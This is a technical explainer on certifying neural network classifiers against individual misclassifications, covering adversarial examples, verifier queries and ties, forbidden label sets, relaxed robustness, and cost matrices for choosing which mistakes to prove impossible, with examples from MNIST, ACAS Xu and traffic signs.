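# Certifying neural network classifiers label by label, and reporting partly verified results

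## Background: classifiers, small input changes and what a verifier answers

A neural network classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as an image or a set of sensor readings, one label from a fixed list. Certifying a classifier means proving that it behaves as required on every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried. Label-by-label certification uses a separate proof for each wrong label. For example, one proof may show that the classifier labels no input in the set "red", and another that it labels none "yellow". This is useful because some of these proofs often succeed where others fail, and because some mistakes do far more harm than others.

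### Scores and predictions

A classifier computes a score, often called a logit, for each label and predicts the label with the highest score. Many networks then apply softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. This keeps the scores in the same order and never changes the prediction, so a proof about the prediction can leave softmax out.

The network computes its scores from the input through layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and applies an activation function. A common choice is the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU is active when z is positive and inactive when z is negative. As long as no ReLU switches between the two, the scores are linear functions of the input and easy to reason about, but switching makes verification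 hard.

Two test cases recur throughout the verification literature. The first, MNIST, is a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so an input is a list of 784 brightness values, and the classifier outputs ten scores, one per digit. An MNIST classifier's mistakes have no practical consequences, but anyone can look at a changed image and judge whether it still shows the same digit.

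ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original design looks up advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware, so its developers explored neural networks as a replacement. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the 45 small networks that resulted, which together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five continuous inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, the angle at which it lies, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Two other quantities, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advisory, determine which network applies. The five outputs score the possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. Each network has six hidden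 layers with 300 ReLUs in total.

ACAS Xu chooses the advisory with the lowest score, while an image classifier chooses the label with the highest. Reusing a query written for an image classifier therefore requires reversing the inequality or flipping the sign of every score. Otherwise the proof is about the worst advisory rather than the one the aircraft would follow.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier give it a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel in its valid range. Their search was only approximate, but for every network they studied and every sample they tried, they found a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original. They called these images adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining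 and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described them as inputs with small, deliberately worst-case changes that make the network give a wrong answer with high confidence.

That definition concerns the worst case, and good behaviour under random noise is weak evidence about it. Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial changes with random noise on MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, while adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 made the network misclassify every image. Szegedy and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples lie in low-probability pockets of the input space, which random sampling around an image rarely hits.

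### Regions and distances

To say that no small change causes a mistake, we have to define "small". Usually we choose a distance and a radius, and the region is all valid inputs within that radius of a central one. Three distances are common. Suppose a two-pixel image changes from brightnesses (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.1), so that the pixels move by 0.3 and 0.4.

- The L1 distance adds up the changes: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
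- The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance: √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
- The L-infinity distance is the largest single change: 0.4.

With a radius of 0.5, the changed image lies outside the L1 region, exactly on the edge of the L2 region, and inside the L-infinity region. In two dimensions, these regions are a diamond, a disc and a square, each inside the next. A proof over the square therefore also covers the disc and the diamond of the same radius, but a proof over the diamond does not cover the corners of the square. The square has twice the area of the diamond, and this ratio grows quickly with the number of pixels. With 784 pixels, the ratio of volumes is 784 factorial, a number with more than 1,900 digits. "Robust within 0.1" means very little without knowing which distance was used and how the inputs are scaled.

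For MNIST, an L-infinity radius of 0.1 lets every pixel change by up to 0.1 simultaneously. A region can also be a box of physical values with no central input. For example, one ACAS Xu property covers every situation in which the intruder is distant and much slower than the drone.

### Why testing and attacking are not enough

Even a small region contains too many inputs to test one by one. An L-infinity region around an MNIST image has up to 2^784 corners, plus all the points between them. Developers had tested earlier versions of the collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues judge that such testing cannot rule out faulty behaviour in networks with continuous inputs.

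Attacks search for misclassified inputs more effectively than random tests do. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the input in small steps that each increase the network's error, and moves the input back whenever it leaves the region. PGD can still miss a misclassified input. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018), 200 PGD steps with 10 random restarts failed to change the classification of an MNIST "eight" at a radius of 0.1, but an exhaustive search of the same region found an input that the network classified as a "two". According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a network may look robust because the attack's optimisation problem is badly conditioned, the gradients that steer the attack are uninformative, or the attack is weak.

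An attack can settle whether an adversarial example exists only by finding one. A verifier can also prove that none exists. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, ran a verifier on an MNIST classifier at an L-infinity radius of 0.1. It found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and proved that none exists for the rest. Across their experiments, the verifier also found adversarial examples that a strong gradient attack had missed.

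### "Unsatisfiable" is the good answer

A verifier takes a network, a region and a property. For one wrong label, called the target label, the query is whether any input in the region gives the target label a score at least as high as the expected label's.

A solver decides whether any input meets a list of constraints. To prove that a property holds for every input, we give the solver constraints that describe a violation. If no input meets them, the property holds. Newcomers often read the result backwards because the query is a request for a counterexample.

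| Reply | What the solver established | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiable (UNSAT) | No input in the region breaks the property | Proven |
| Satisfiable (SAT) | An input breaks it, and here it is | Violated |
| Unknown or timeout | Nothing either way | Unresolved |

Katz and colleagues asked, for example, whether an ACAS Xu network could ever advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead. The verifier returned UNSAT for all 42 networks they checked, meaning that none of them could. Another property required a network to output either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" when vertical separation was large and the previous advisory was "weak left". The verifier returned SAT, with an input on which the network disagreed with the original lookup table. The field's annual contest still follows this convention and treats each specification as the definition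 of a counterexample, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

A proof also covers only what the query contains. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robustness certificate shows only that a prediction is stable, so a classifier that is confidently wrong at the central input may be provably wrong at all the inputs around it. The expected label has to come from somewhere other than the network.

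### Sound and complete

A sound verifier never reports a false property as proven. A complete verifier always reaches an answer, given enough time. A verifier can have either property without the other. A program that prints "unresolved" for every query is sound but incomplete, while one that prints "proven" for every query is complete by this definition but unsound. A certificate depends on the verifier being sound. If a sound verifier is incomplete, the only consequence is that some queries, possibly many, go unanswered.

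Tjeng and colleagues attribute the difference between complete and incomplete verifiers to how they treat the set of outputs that the network can produce over the region. Complete verifiers use the exact set, while incomplete ones use a larger, simpler set that contains it and so sometimes cannot rule out a mistake that the network never makes there. A complete verifier can also leave queries open under a time limit, but raising the limit can resolve more of them. These properties belong to the algorithms; rounding errors and bugs in the programs that run them are a separate problem.

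### How verifiers work

Constraint solving turns the network and the query into one system of equations and inequalities. The weighted sums, the region (if it has flat sides) and the comparison of two scores are all linear, so the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear systems, can handle them. The ReLUs are not linear. Solving a separate linear problem for every combination of active and inactive ReLUs would mean up to 2^300 problems for an ACAS Xu network. Reluplex delays splitting ReLUs into these cases. It represents each ReLU by two variables, its input and its output, lets their values temporarily break the ReLU rule, and repairs the violations one by one. In the experiments of Katz and colleagues, it split a ReLU into active and inactive cases only if five repairs had failed to fix it, and many ReLUs never needed a split. Tjeng and colleagues solve the same kind of system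 with mixed-integer programming, where each undecided ReLU gets a variable that must be 0 or 1.

Bound propagation pushes ranges through the network instead of single values. In its simplest form, interval bound propagation, a layer with weights W and constants b turns a box with centre μ and half-width r into a box with centre Wμ + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU is then applied to both ends of each range. If the lower end of the expected label's score range is above the upper end of the target label's, the target is excluded. Gowal and colleagues put the computation at about two ordinary runs of the network. The method is fast, but its bounds are loose. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, the expected label's score is ReLU(x) + 0.6, and the target label's score is ReLU(x). The margin, expected score minus target score, is always 0.6.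 Interval arithmetic gives the expected score a range of 0.6 to 1.6 and the target score a range of 0 to 1, so it can only guarantee a margin of at least −0.4, because it doesn't account for both scores depending on the same x. Methods that bound each neuron by linear functions of the input are tighter, but they can also fail to prove a true property.

Branch and bound recovers the missing answers by splitting the problem. When the range of x is cut in half, the same interval arithmetic gives a worst margin of 0.1 on each half, which proves the property everywhere. In general, as *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes it, the verifier splits the region, or takes a neuron that could be active or inactive and fixes it to one state in each part, then computes bounds for each part. The property holds if every part is proved and fails if any part contains a counterexample. The number of parts can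 grow exponentially, so much of the engineering goes into choosing good splits. According to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), most modern verifiers combine case splitting with bound propagation in this way, including α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition.

### What exact answers cost

For ReLU networks, deciding whether a region contains a counterexample is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick because it only requires running the network, but every known method for finding one or ruling one out takes exponential time in the worst case. Katz and colleagues published this result in 2017, but their proof had gaps. Sälzer and Lange filled them in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), in part by showing that if a counterexample exists, one exists that is short enough to write down. They also showed that the problem is hard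 even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that it is also hard for deep networks only four neurons wide.

The opposite question, whether the property holds on the whole region, is coNP-hard. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved this for two-layer networks with one output and for any region that contains an open set, so shrinking the region does not remove the worst-case hardness.

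In practice, verification is much faster over a small region, because most ReLUs never switch between active and inactive there and the verifier can treat them as linear. Around one ACAS Xu input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove robustness at an L-infinity radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) at a radius of 0.1. Tjeng and colleagues could verify networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs partly because a large fraction of them provably stayed active or inactive.

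### Why single labels

Full robustness guarantees that every input in the region receives the expected label. Proving it takes one query per wrong label, so nine for an MNIST digit and four for an ACAS Xu advisory, and a single counterexample disproves it. Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) argue in *DeepSafe* that this standard may be too strict for many networks. They give the example of a self-driving car whose network labels traffic lights as red, yellow or green. The network must never label a green light red or a red light green, but labelling a green light yellow may be tolerable because the car still commits no traffic violation. If the region around an image of a green light contains an input that the network labels yellow, full robustness fails, but a proof that no input in the region is labelled red still holds. Gopinath and colleagues call that guarantee targeted robustness.

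## Stating the guarantee for one target label

Targeted robustness means the classifier never predicts the target label. An UNSAT answer to whether the target can score at least as high as the expected label is enough to prove this, but a SAT answer doesn't disprove it, because the target can score that high without being predicted.

### Two guarantees and their queries

Let R be the region, e the expected label, t the target label, and sᵢ(x) the score of label i at input x. The classifier outputs the label with the highest score.

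| | Guarantee | Query for the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | At every x in R, s_e(x) > s_t(x) | Is there an x in R with s_t(x) ≥ s_e(x)? |
| Exclusion | At every x in R, some label j has s_j(x) > s_t(x) | Is there an x in R with s_t(x) ≥ s_j(x) for every other label j? |

The pairwise guarantee is that the margin is positive throughout the region. The exclusion guarantee, which is targeted robustness, is that the classifier never predicts the target label there.

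The pairwise guarantee implies exclusion, because if the expected label outscores the target at every input in R, the classifier never predicts the target there. Exclusion does not imply the pairwise guarantee. For example, a classifier might score an image of a green light 1 for green, 2 for red and 3 for yellow, and give the same scores everywhere in R. The pairwise guarantee for red fails because red outscores green, but exclusion holds because the classifier always predicts yellow.

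That classifier is wrong everywhere, but exclusion can also hold without the pairwise guarantee around a correctly classified image. Suppose a number u between 0 and 1 describes the inputs in the region, and the scores are green 3 − 2u, yellow 1 + 2u and red 1.5. The classifier predicts green when u is below 0.5 and yellow when it is above. It never predicts red, because the higher of the other two scores is always at least 2. Yet red outscores green when u is above 0.75, so the pairwise guarantee fails. Yellow outscores red only when u is above 0.25. A verifier that compares red with one fixed label therefore can't prove exclusion over the whole region at once. It can prove it by splitting the region at u = 0.5 and comparing red with green on the lower half and with yellow on the upper half.

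Proving exclusion for every wrong label also proves every pairwise guarantee. Some label must have the highest score at each input, so if no wrong label ever has it, even in a tie, the expected label outscores all the others. The choice between the two guarantees therefore matters only when some target labels remain unproven.

### Reading a pairwise counterexample

Gopinath and colleagues use the pairwise query, and they note that a solution to it need not give the target label the highest score. Ties aside, a solution does disprove full robustness, because the expected label scores below the target. To find out which label the network assigns to the counterexample, we have to run the network on it and compare all the scores. If the target scores highest, exclusion fails too. If a third label scores highest, exclusion is still undecided, and the verifier needs the exclusion query to settle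 it. In the first traffic-light example, a report that the network can classify the green light as red would be false, even though the verifier answered the pairwise query correctly.

The exclusion query takes only a few more lines to write. Here are both queries for red in VNN-LIB, the query language of the annual verification contest, without the lines that declare the network and describe the region:

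```
; Y[0,0] is green, Y[0,1] is red, Y[0,2] is yellow

; pairwise query
(assert (>= Y[0,1] Y[0,0]))

; exclusion query
(assert (>= Y[0,1] Y[0,0]))
(assert (>= Y[0,1] Y[0,2]))
```

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) requires a solution to make all the assertions true at once, so the extra assertion in the exclusion query can only remove solutions. Every counterexample to exclusion is therefore also a counterexample to the pairwise guarantee. For an MNIST digit, the exclusion query has nine comparisons and the pairwise query has one.

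Some published definitions are stronger than the pairwise guarantee. Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, want to show that a network won't confuse a "Stop" sign with a "60 kph" sign, even if a less dangerous confusion, such as with "No Passing", is easier to cause. They let a chosen subset of the pixels change and require the true label's lowest possible score to be above the target's highest possible score. These two scores may occur at different inputs, so the condition can fail even when the pairwise guarantee holds. This happens in the earlier interval-arithmetic example, where the margin is always positive but the score ranges overlap.

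Even when the condition holds, a label other than the true one and the target can still score highest. A "Stop" sign can therefore pass Wang and colleagues' test and still be classified as "No Passing", although they describe their result as showing that the original classification persists. They also offer an optional constraint, which they don't use in their evaluation, that the target's highest score must exceed the highest score of every other wrong label. With that constraint, the true label's lowest score is above every wrong label's highest score, which amounts to full robustness over the chosen pixels.

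### Ties

When two labels tie for the highest score, the prediction depends on how the program breaks ties. For example, it may take the label that comes first in its list. A guarantee that ignores ties can therefore be false for the program's predictions even when it is true for the scores.

To prove that the expected label always scores strictly higher than the target (>), we need to ask the solver whether the target can score higher or the same (≥). If we ask only whether the target can score strictly higher, UNSAT proves only that the expected label never scores lower, and the program might still choose the target at a tie. Gopinath and colleagues correctly use a weak inequality (≥) in the query, but they also use one in the guarantee, which therefore claims less than they proved and doesn't rule out ties.

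With the weak query, an UNSAT result holds however the program breaks ties. But a counterexample may be a tie that the program breaks in favour of the expected label. Running the deployed program on that input shows whether this has happened.

Many verifiers treat the network as an exact function of real numbers, but the deployed network computes with limited precision. In VNN-LIB 2.0, whoever writes the query chooses how to handle this difference. Declaring the inputs and outputs as "real" permits exact arithmetic but, as Roy and colleagues explain, means accepting that the answer may be wrong for the network as it runs. Two scores near 1 that differ by a billionth can round to the same 32-bit number, so a strict inequality between real numbers may become a tie in practice. One precaution is to require a minimum margin δ by asking whether s_t(x) ≥ s_e(x) − δ can hold. UNSAT then means that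 the margin is greater than δ everywhere. This helps only if δ is larger than the rounding error in the difference between the scores.

### Guarantees with no expected label

The exclusion query doesn't include the expected label, so we can use it when nobody has specified the correct label. This suits ACAS Xu, because when an intruder is straight ahead and closing, a left turn and a right turn may both be acceptable, but "clear of conflict" is not.

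CAISAR's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for a platform that passes specifications to several verifiers, works through this property. The region is a box of encounters in which the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, and flying towards the drone, with both aircraft moving fast. The requirement is that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest, and therefore winning, score. The query is the exclusion query with the inequalities reversed. The verifier searches the box for an encounter where the score for "clear of conflict" is less than or equal to each of the other four. "Never strong left" has the same form, with strong left in place of "clear of conflict".

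The tutorial states the property twice, and the two versions differ at ties. The explanation requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be greater than or equal to at least one other score, while the specification file requires it to be strictly greater. If "clear of conflict" and "weak left" tie for the lowest score, the drone may receive "clear of conflict". The explanation's version still holds in that case, but the file's version fails, as it should. CAISAR checked the file's version on two of the networks with a limit of ten minutes. The verifier nnenum proved it for both networks, while the verifier Marabou proved it for one and timed out on the other.

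Other ACAS Xu properties also concern only the outputs but don't determine which advisory the network chooses. For a distant and much slower intruder, one property requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500, and another requires that this score never be the highest of the five, so that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option. A network could satisfy both properties and still advise a strong turn.

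### Forbidden and allowed sets

Often more than one label is unacceptable, so we can divide the labels into a forbidden set F and an allowed set A, and require every prediction in the region to come from A. This covers both full robustness, where A contains only the expected label, and exclusion, where F contains only the target. The choice of F depends on how much harm each mistake would do, which a cost matrix can record.

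The pairwise guarantee doesn't fit this scheme, because predictions alone don't determine whether it holds. Suppose the scores are green 2, red 1 and yellow 3. The classifier predicts yellow, as it did when the scores were green 1, red 2 and yellow 3, but the pairwise guarantee for red holds only with the new scores.

To check a forbidden set, we search the region for an input at which some label in F scores at least as high as every label in A. We don't need comparisons within F, since it doesn't matter which forbidden label scores highest. One ACAS Xu property forbids both strong turns when vertical separation is large. Its query has two alternatives, one for each strong turn, each comparing that turn with the three remaining advisories. In the original experiments, the verifier timed out on this property, whose region covers almost every possible encounter. The property from the previous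 section that allows only "clear of conflict" and "weak left" has three alternatives with two comparisons each.

Such a query is an "or" of several "ands". VNN-LIB can express it, but according to Afzal, Akshay and Gupta (2025), in *Verifying rich robustness properties for neural networks*, most leading verifiers work best with output conditions made only of "ands" or only of "ors". The gradient attacks that verifiers use to find counterexamples quickly don't always work on the mixture either. The simplest remedy is to send one query per forbidden label. The set is excluded if every query returns UNSAT, and a single valid counterexample refutes the guarantee. CAISAR performs a similar split for Marabou, which doesn't support disjunctions. Afzal and colleagues instead add a few ReLU layers to the end of the network that reduce the whole condition to the sign of one number, with a bounded error.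 On a suite of 8,870 benchmarks, their method clearly outperformed direct encodings of the same properties.

Afzal and colleagues also relax the guarantee by tolerating mistakes that the network makes with low confidence. Confidence here is the softmax value of the predicted label, as a percentage. To ignore mistakes below a threshold of τ percent (50 or more), they check whether any input in the region gives a wrong label a score at least δ = −ln(100/τ − 1) higher than every other label's score. For τ = 80, δ is about 1.39, and an UNSAT result proves that no input in the region is misclassified with more than 80% confidence. A SAT result is less informative, because the condition on the scores only approximates softmax. With ten labels and τ = 80, it guarantees only that the mistake has at least 31% confidence.

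### Relaxed top-k and affinity robustness

Sometimes several labels are reasonable for the same input. If a satellite image shows a road crossing a river, it may not matter much whether the classifier answers "highway" or "river". In *Relaxing Local Robustness*, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) propose two guarantees for such cases, both based on the set of the k highest-scoring labels at an input. A classifier is top-k robust on a region if this set is the same at every input in the region, though the order of the labels may change.

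Top-k robustness alone isn't a weaker version of full robustness. Suppose the central scores are 10, 5 and 4.5, and each can change by up to 1 within the region. The first label always wins, but the second and third can change places, so the classifier is top-1 robust and not top-2 robust. Leino and Fredrikson therefore define two relaxations:

- Relaxed top-K robustness requires the classifier to be top-k robust for at least one k from 1 to K.
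- Affinity robustness requires it to be top-k robust for some k whose top-k set lies inside one of several groups of labels chosen in advance, called affinity sets.

Their printed formulas let k vary from one input to the next, but their proofs use one k for the whole region.

Either guarantee yields an allowed set, since the winning label always belongs to the stable top-k set. To exclude a target label this way, we check that it is outside that set. We also have to check that the expected label is inside, because the guarantee doesn't depend on the true label. Affinity robustness is a stronger property than an allowed set, because every label in the stable set must outscore every label outside it. In the traffic-light example with the number u, the predictions are always green or yellow, so {green, yellow} is an allowed set. But at u = 1 the two highest scores belong to yellow and red,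 so affinity robustness fails for {green, yellow}.

Leino and Fredrikson certify both properties with Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. Let K_ji be such a limit for the difference s_j − s_i. Within a distance ε of the central input x, that difference can fall by at most εK_ji. So the classifier is top-k robust if

s_j(x) − s_i(x) > εK_ji

for every label j in the top k and every label i outside it. Suppose the central scores are green 5.0, yellow 4.6 and red 2.0, and no difference can change by more than 1. The gap of 0.4 between green and yellow is too small for k = 1. For k = 2, the smallest gap is the 2.6 between yellow and red, so the set {green, yellow} is stable and the classifier never predicts red. For a single pairwise guarantee, one such comparison is enough.

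Leino and Fredrikson build this test into the network as an extra "reject" output, which scores highest when no suitable k passes. Certifying an input then takes little more computation than running the network. The test is sound if the Lipschitz limits are valid, but loose limits can make the network reject inputs on which the property holds. Leino and Fredrikson trained a separate network for each guarantee and tested it on image collections with overlapping or closely related labels, at an L2 radius of 0.141. The figures below come from the published version of their paper.

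| Images | Guarantee | Certified, with the true label in the stable set | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite, 10 labels) | Full robustness | 74.9% | 20.4% |
| | Affinity: highway and river may join any label | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| | Affinity: the two crop labels may also mix | 81.9% | 15.1% |
| | Relaxed top-3 | 90.8% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (objects, 100 labels) | Full robustness | 28.1% | 64.0% |
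| | Affinity: 20 groups of 5 related labels | 32.3% | 59.9% |
| | Relaxed top-5 | 36.0% | 56.2% |

Part of the gain comes from a more lenient criterion, since a stable set of three labels counts as a success if any of them is right. But about 80% of the certified images had a stable top-1 label, so most of the guarantees were tight. The relaxation also helped where labels overlap. The network trained for full robustness rejected 39% of the EuroSAT highway images, and the relaxed top-3 network certified 72% of those, often with a set such as "highway" and "annual crop". On CIFAR-100, 78% of the images that the relaxed top-5 network certified had a stable set within one of the 20 groups, although the network was trained without those groups.

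Leino and Fredrikson also applied affinity robustness to ACAS Xu. Their affinity sets were pairs of neighbouring advisories, so the advice could change between left and hard left, for example, but not from left to right. They labelled random encounters with a public ACAS Xu network and trained a new network on them. At an L2 radius of 0.01, the new network was certified and correct on 74.9% of the inputs and rejected 19.5%. Certifying a whole batch took milliseconds, whereas the solver DeepSafe used took hours for each region. But they had trained the new network to be easy to certify, and its guarantees don't apply to the network that supplied the labels.

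## Deciding which misclassifications must be ruled out

A forbidden set covers regions that share one expected label, so planning a whole certification requires a set for every label. A cost matrix records all these sets in one table. Each row is a true label, each column is a label the classifier might give instead, and each cell holds a number for the harm that mistake would do. Mistakes with zero harm need no proof, and each nonzero cell becomes one label query for every region whose expected label is in that row.

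### From harms to queries

Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, built such a matrix with failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that lists the ways a system can fail and grades the consequences. They graded confusions between traffic signs as 0 (no safety risk), 1 (minor effects, accident unlikely) or 2 (possible serious accident). Here is part of their matrix for a collection of German signs:

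| True sign | Read as stop | Go right | Danger | Limit 60 | Limit 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | – | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Go right | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Danger | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 |
| Limit 60 | 2 | 1 | 1 | – | 2 |
| Limit 120 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | – |

Of the 20 possible mistakes, 8 have a cost of zero in the matrix, so only the other 12 need a query. A region around an image of a stop sign needs two queries instead of four. With 100 images of each sign, the total is 1,200 queries instead of 2,000, or 600 if we only require proofs at level 2. The size of a non-zero cost can determine which queries get the most computing time and how much weight a failure gets, but it doesn't change the query itself.

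The zeros deserve the most scrutiny because nobody will check those cells. Gao and colleagues gave a zero to reading "stop" as "go right", although a car that turns right without stopping could hit someone. In their matrix for a second collection of signs, they put reading "stop" as "front or right" at level 1. It is safer to start with a nonzero value in every cell and require a written reason for each zero.

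Gao and colleagues used their matrix to weight the votes of three networks, not to certify them, and they multiplied each severity by how often the mistake occurred on test images. For certification against attacks, we should leave out the frequency because an attacker can change it. For example, one of their networks made 33 level-2 mistakes on ordinary images and 539 on the same images after a PGD attack.

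### Who sets the costs

Misclassification costs depend heavily on the application, and *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) recommends setting them with experts in the task. Even with expert input, the costs depend on what they are based on. For traffic signs, *Symbolic Perception Risk in Autonomous Driving* (2023) uses estimated fines and vehicle damage, and describes the costs as user-specific. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) starts from traffic law instead, and concludes that most confusions between legal categories directly break a rule and are therefore critical. A cost matrix based on this conclusion would have few zeros, so few queries could be skipped.

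A clinician and a patient may disagree about how bad a missed disease is compared with a false alarm. *Never mind the metrics* (2022) recommends stating the assumption openly, even if it is that both errors are equally bad. People may find it easier to compare outcomes than to put a number on how bad each error is. In a small study in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022), ten participants compared pairs of tables showing a cancer test's right and wrong diagnoses, and the researchers inferred from their choices how bad they considered each error. That study covered only two classes. For *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, dermatologists covered more conditions by writing a table with a reward or penalty for each pair of true and predicted conditions. Training with this table significantly raised the share of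 melanomas that the model detected, to 79.5%, mainly because it recognized melanomas that an earlier model had classified as moles.

Mistaking one label for another need not have the same cost as the reverse mistake. Confusing speed limits of 60 and 120 is at level 2 either way, but an attacker who writes malware gains only if the detector classifies it as harmless, so the matrix for that attack has a single non-zero cell. False alarms still matter in everyday use, and Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, note that the costs for security and for ordinary errors are therefore unlikely to match. One solution is to keep two matrices, one to choose the label queries and another to score the classifier's mistakes on ordinary test data.

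### Training a network to fit the matrix

Zhang and Evans introduced certified robustness weighted by a cost matrix. For an image x of class j, let Ω_j be the set of labels with a non-zero cost in row j. For each target k in Ω_j, they compute J_jk(x), a guaranteed lower bound on the margin between j and k over an L-infinity region around x. The image is certified if all these bounds are at least zero. This is the pairwise guarantee for each target, except that it allows ties. Their "cost-sensitive robust error" is the share of images that fail this test, among images of classes with a non-empty Ω_j. When the costs differ, they instead use the "robust cost", which is the total cost of an image's targets with negative bounds, averaged over the images.

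The bounds come from a method by Wong and Kolter, which takes each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative and replaces its graph with a triangle that contains it. Finding the smallest margin then becomes a linear program, and the method computes a lower bound on its solution without solving it. Since these bounds can be loose, the robust error is only an upper limit on the share of vulnerable images.

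To train a network, Zhang and Evans minimise

average classification loss + α Σ_j (1/N_j) Σ_{x in class j} log(1 + Σ_{k in Ω_j} C_jk exp(−J_jk(x)))

where C_jk is the cost, N_j is the number of training images in class j, and the sum over j skips rows without costs. With one target and a cost of 1, a bound of −2 adds a penalty of 2.13 and a bound of +2 adds only 0.13. Raising the cost to 10 increases the latter to 0.86, so training keeps pushing for a wider margin. Cells with zero cost drop out. The number α sets the weight of robustness against ordinary accuracy, and Zhang and Evans chose it to give the lowest robust error on held-out images while keeping classification error below a limit, 4% for MNIST.

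Zhang and Evans compared their networks with a baseline trained by Wong and Kolter's method to resist all mistakes equally. On MNIST, at a radius of 0.2, the baseline misclassified 3.39% of the test images and had no proof of full robustness for 13.80%. On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, the radius was 2/255 and the baseline misclassified 31.80%. Neither dataset has natural costs, so Zhang and Evans invented tasks by giving some cells of the cost matrix a cost of 1 and the rest 0. The table shows 14 of the 21 tasks.

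| Mistakes with a cost | Uncertified, baseline | Uncertified, cost-sensitive | Classification error, cost-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST** | | | |
| 0 read as 2 | 0.92% | 0.31% | 2.68% |
| 6 read as 5 | 3.55% | 0.42% | 2.49% |
| 4 read as 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% | 3.00% |
| 8 read as anything else | 22.28% | 5.75% | 3.37% |
| Anything else read as 1 | 2.23% | 0.14% | 3.29% |
| Ten most vulnerable pairs | 11.14% | 7.02% | 3.34% |
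| Ten random pairs | 5.01% | 2.18% | 3.18% |
| Odd digits read as anything else | 14.45% | 9.97% | 3.30% |
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
| Frog read as bird | 19.90% | 1.20% | 27.88% |
| Cat read as plane | 9.30% | 2.60% | 28.63% |
| Dog read as anything else | 57.20% | 28.90% | 30.69% |
| Anything else read as ship | 9.42% | 3.06% | 24.80% |
| Animal read as vehicle | 16.67% | 7.42% | 26.65% |
| Vehicle read as animal | 12.07% | 8.00% | 27.60% |

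The gains were generally larger when fewer cells had a cost. For digits read as a 1, the number of images without a proof fell from 198 to 12. For the odd digits, where half of all cells had a cost, the error fell by only about a third.

Zhang and Evans also tried graded costs, loosely based on a forger who alters the digits on a cheque. Only changes to a larger digit had a cost, equal to the square of the difference between the digits, so reading a 1 as a 9 cost 64 and reading it as a 2 cost 1. The robust cost fell from 2.245 to 0.947. When only changes to a smaller digit had a cost, it fell from 3.344 to 1.549.

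Ordinary cost-sensitive learning, which penalises costly mistakes on unmodified images, is no substitute for robustness training. Zhang and Evans tested it on the forger's task, with a small cost added for changes in the other direction. It lowered the average cost of mistakes on unmodified images from 0.054 to 0.016, but the robust cost stayed at 85.197, the value when no costly mistake can be proved impossible on any test image. Their own method reduced the robust cost to 0.915, but its classification error was 3.38%, compared with 0.91% for a network without any robustness training.

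Classification error rose only slightly compared with the robust baseline. The largest increase on any task was from 3.39% to 3.52%, and on CIFAR-10 the error fell every time. But the tables report robustness only for cells with a nonzero cost. The training objective no longer protects the other cells against attack, so they may have become much easier to exploit.

### Fixing the matrix before the results

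Zhang and Evans chose their single pairs after measuring how hard each one was to certify for the baseline network. This was reasonable in an experiment meant to compare two networks on easy, medium and hard pairs. In a certification, choosing pairs this way would let the certifier choose the result. Someone who had seen the baseline's results could report that 99% of the zeros have a proof against being read as a 2, and omit that 10% of the fours have no proof against being read as a 9. The individual proofs would still be valid, but the claim that every harmful mistake had been checked would be worthless, because the certifier would have used the results to decide which mistakes counted as harmful.

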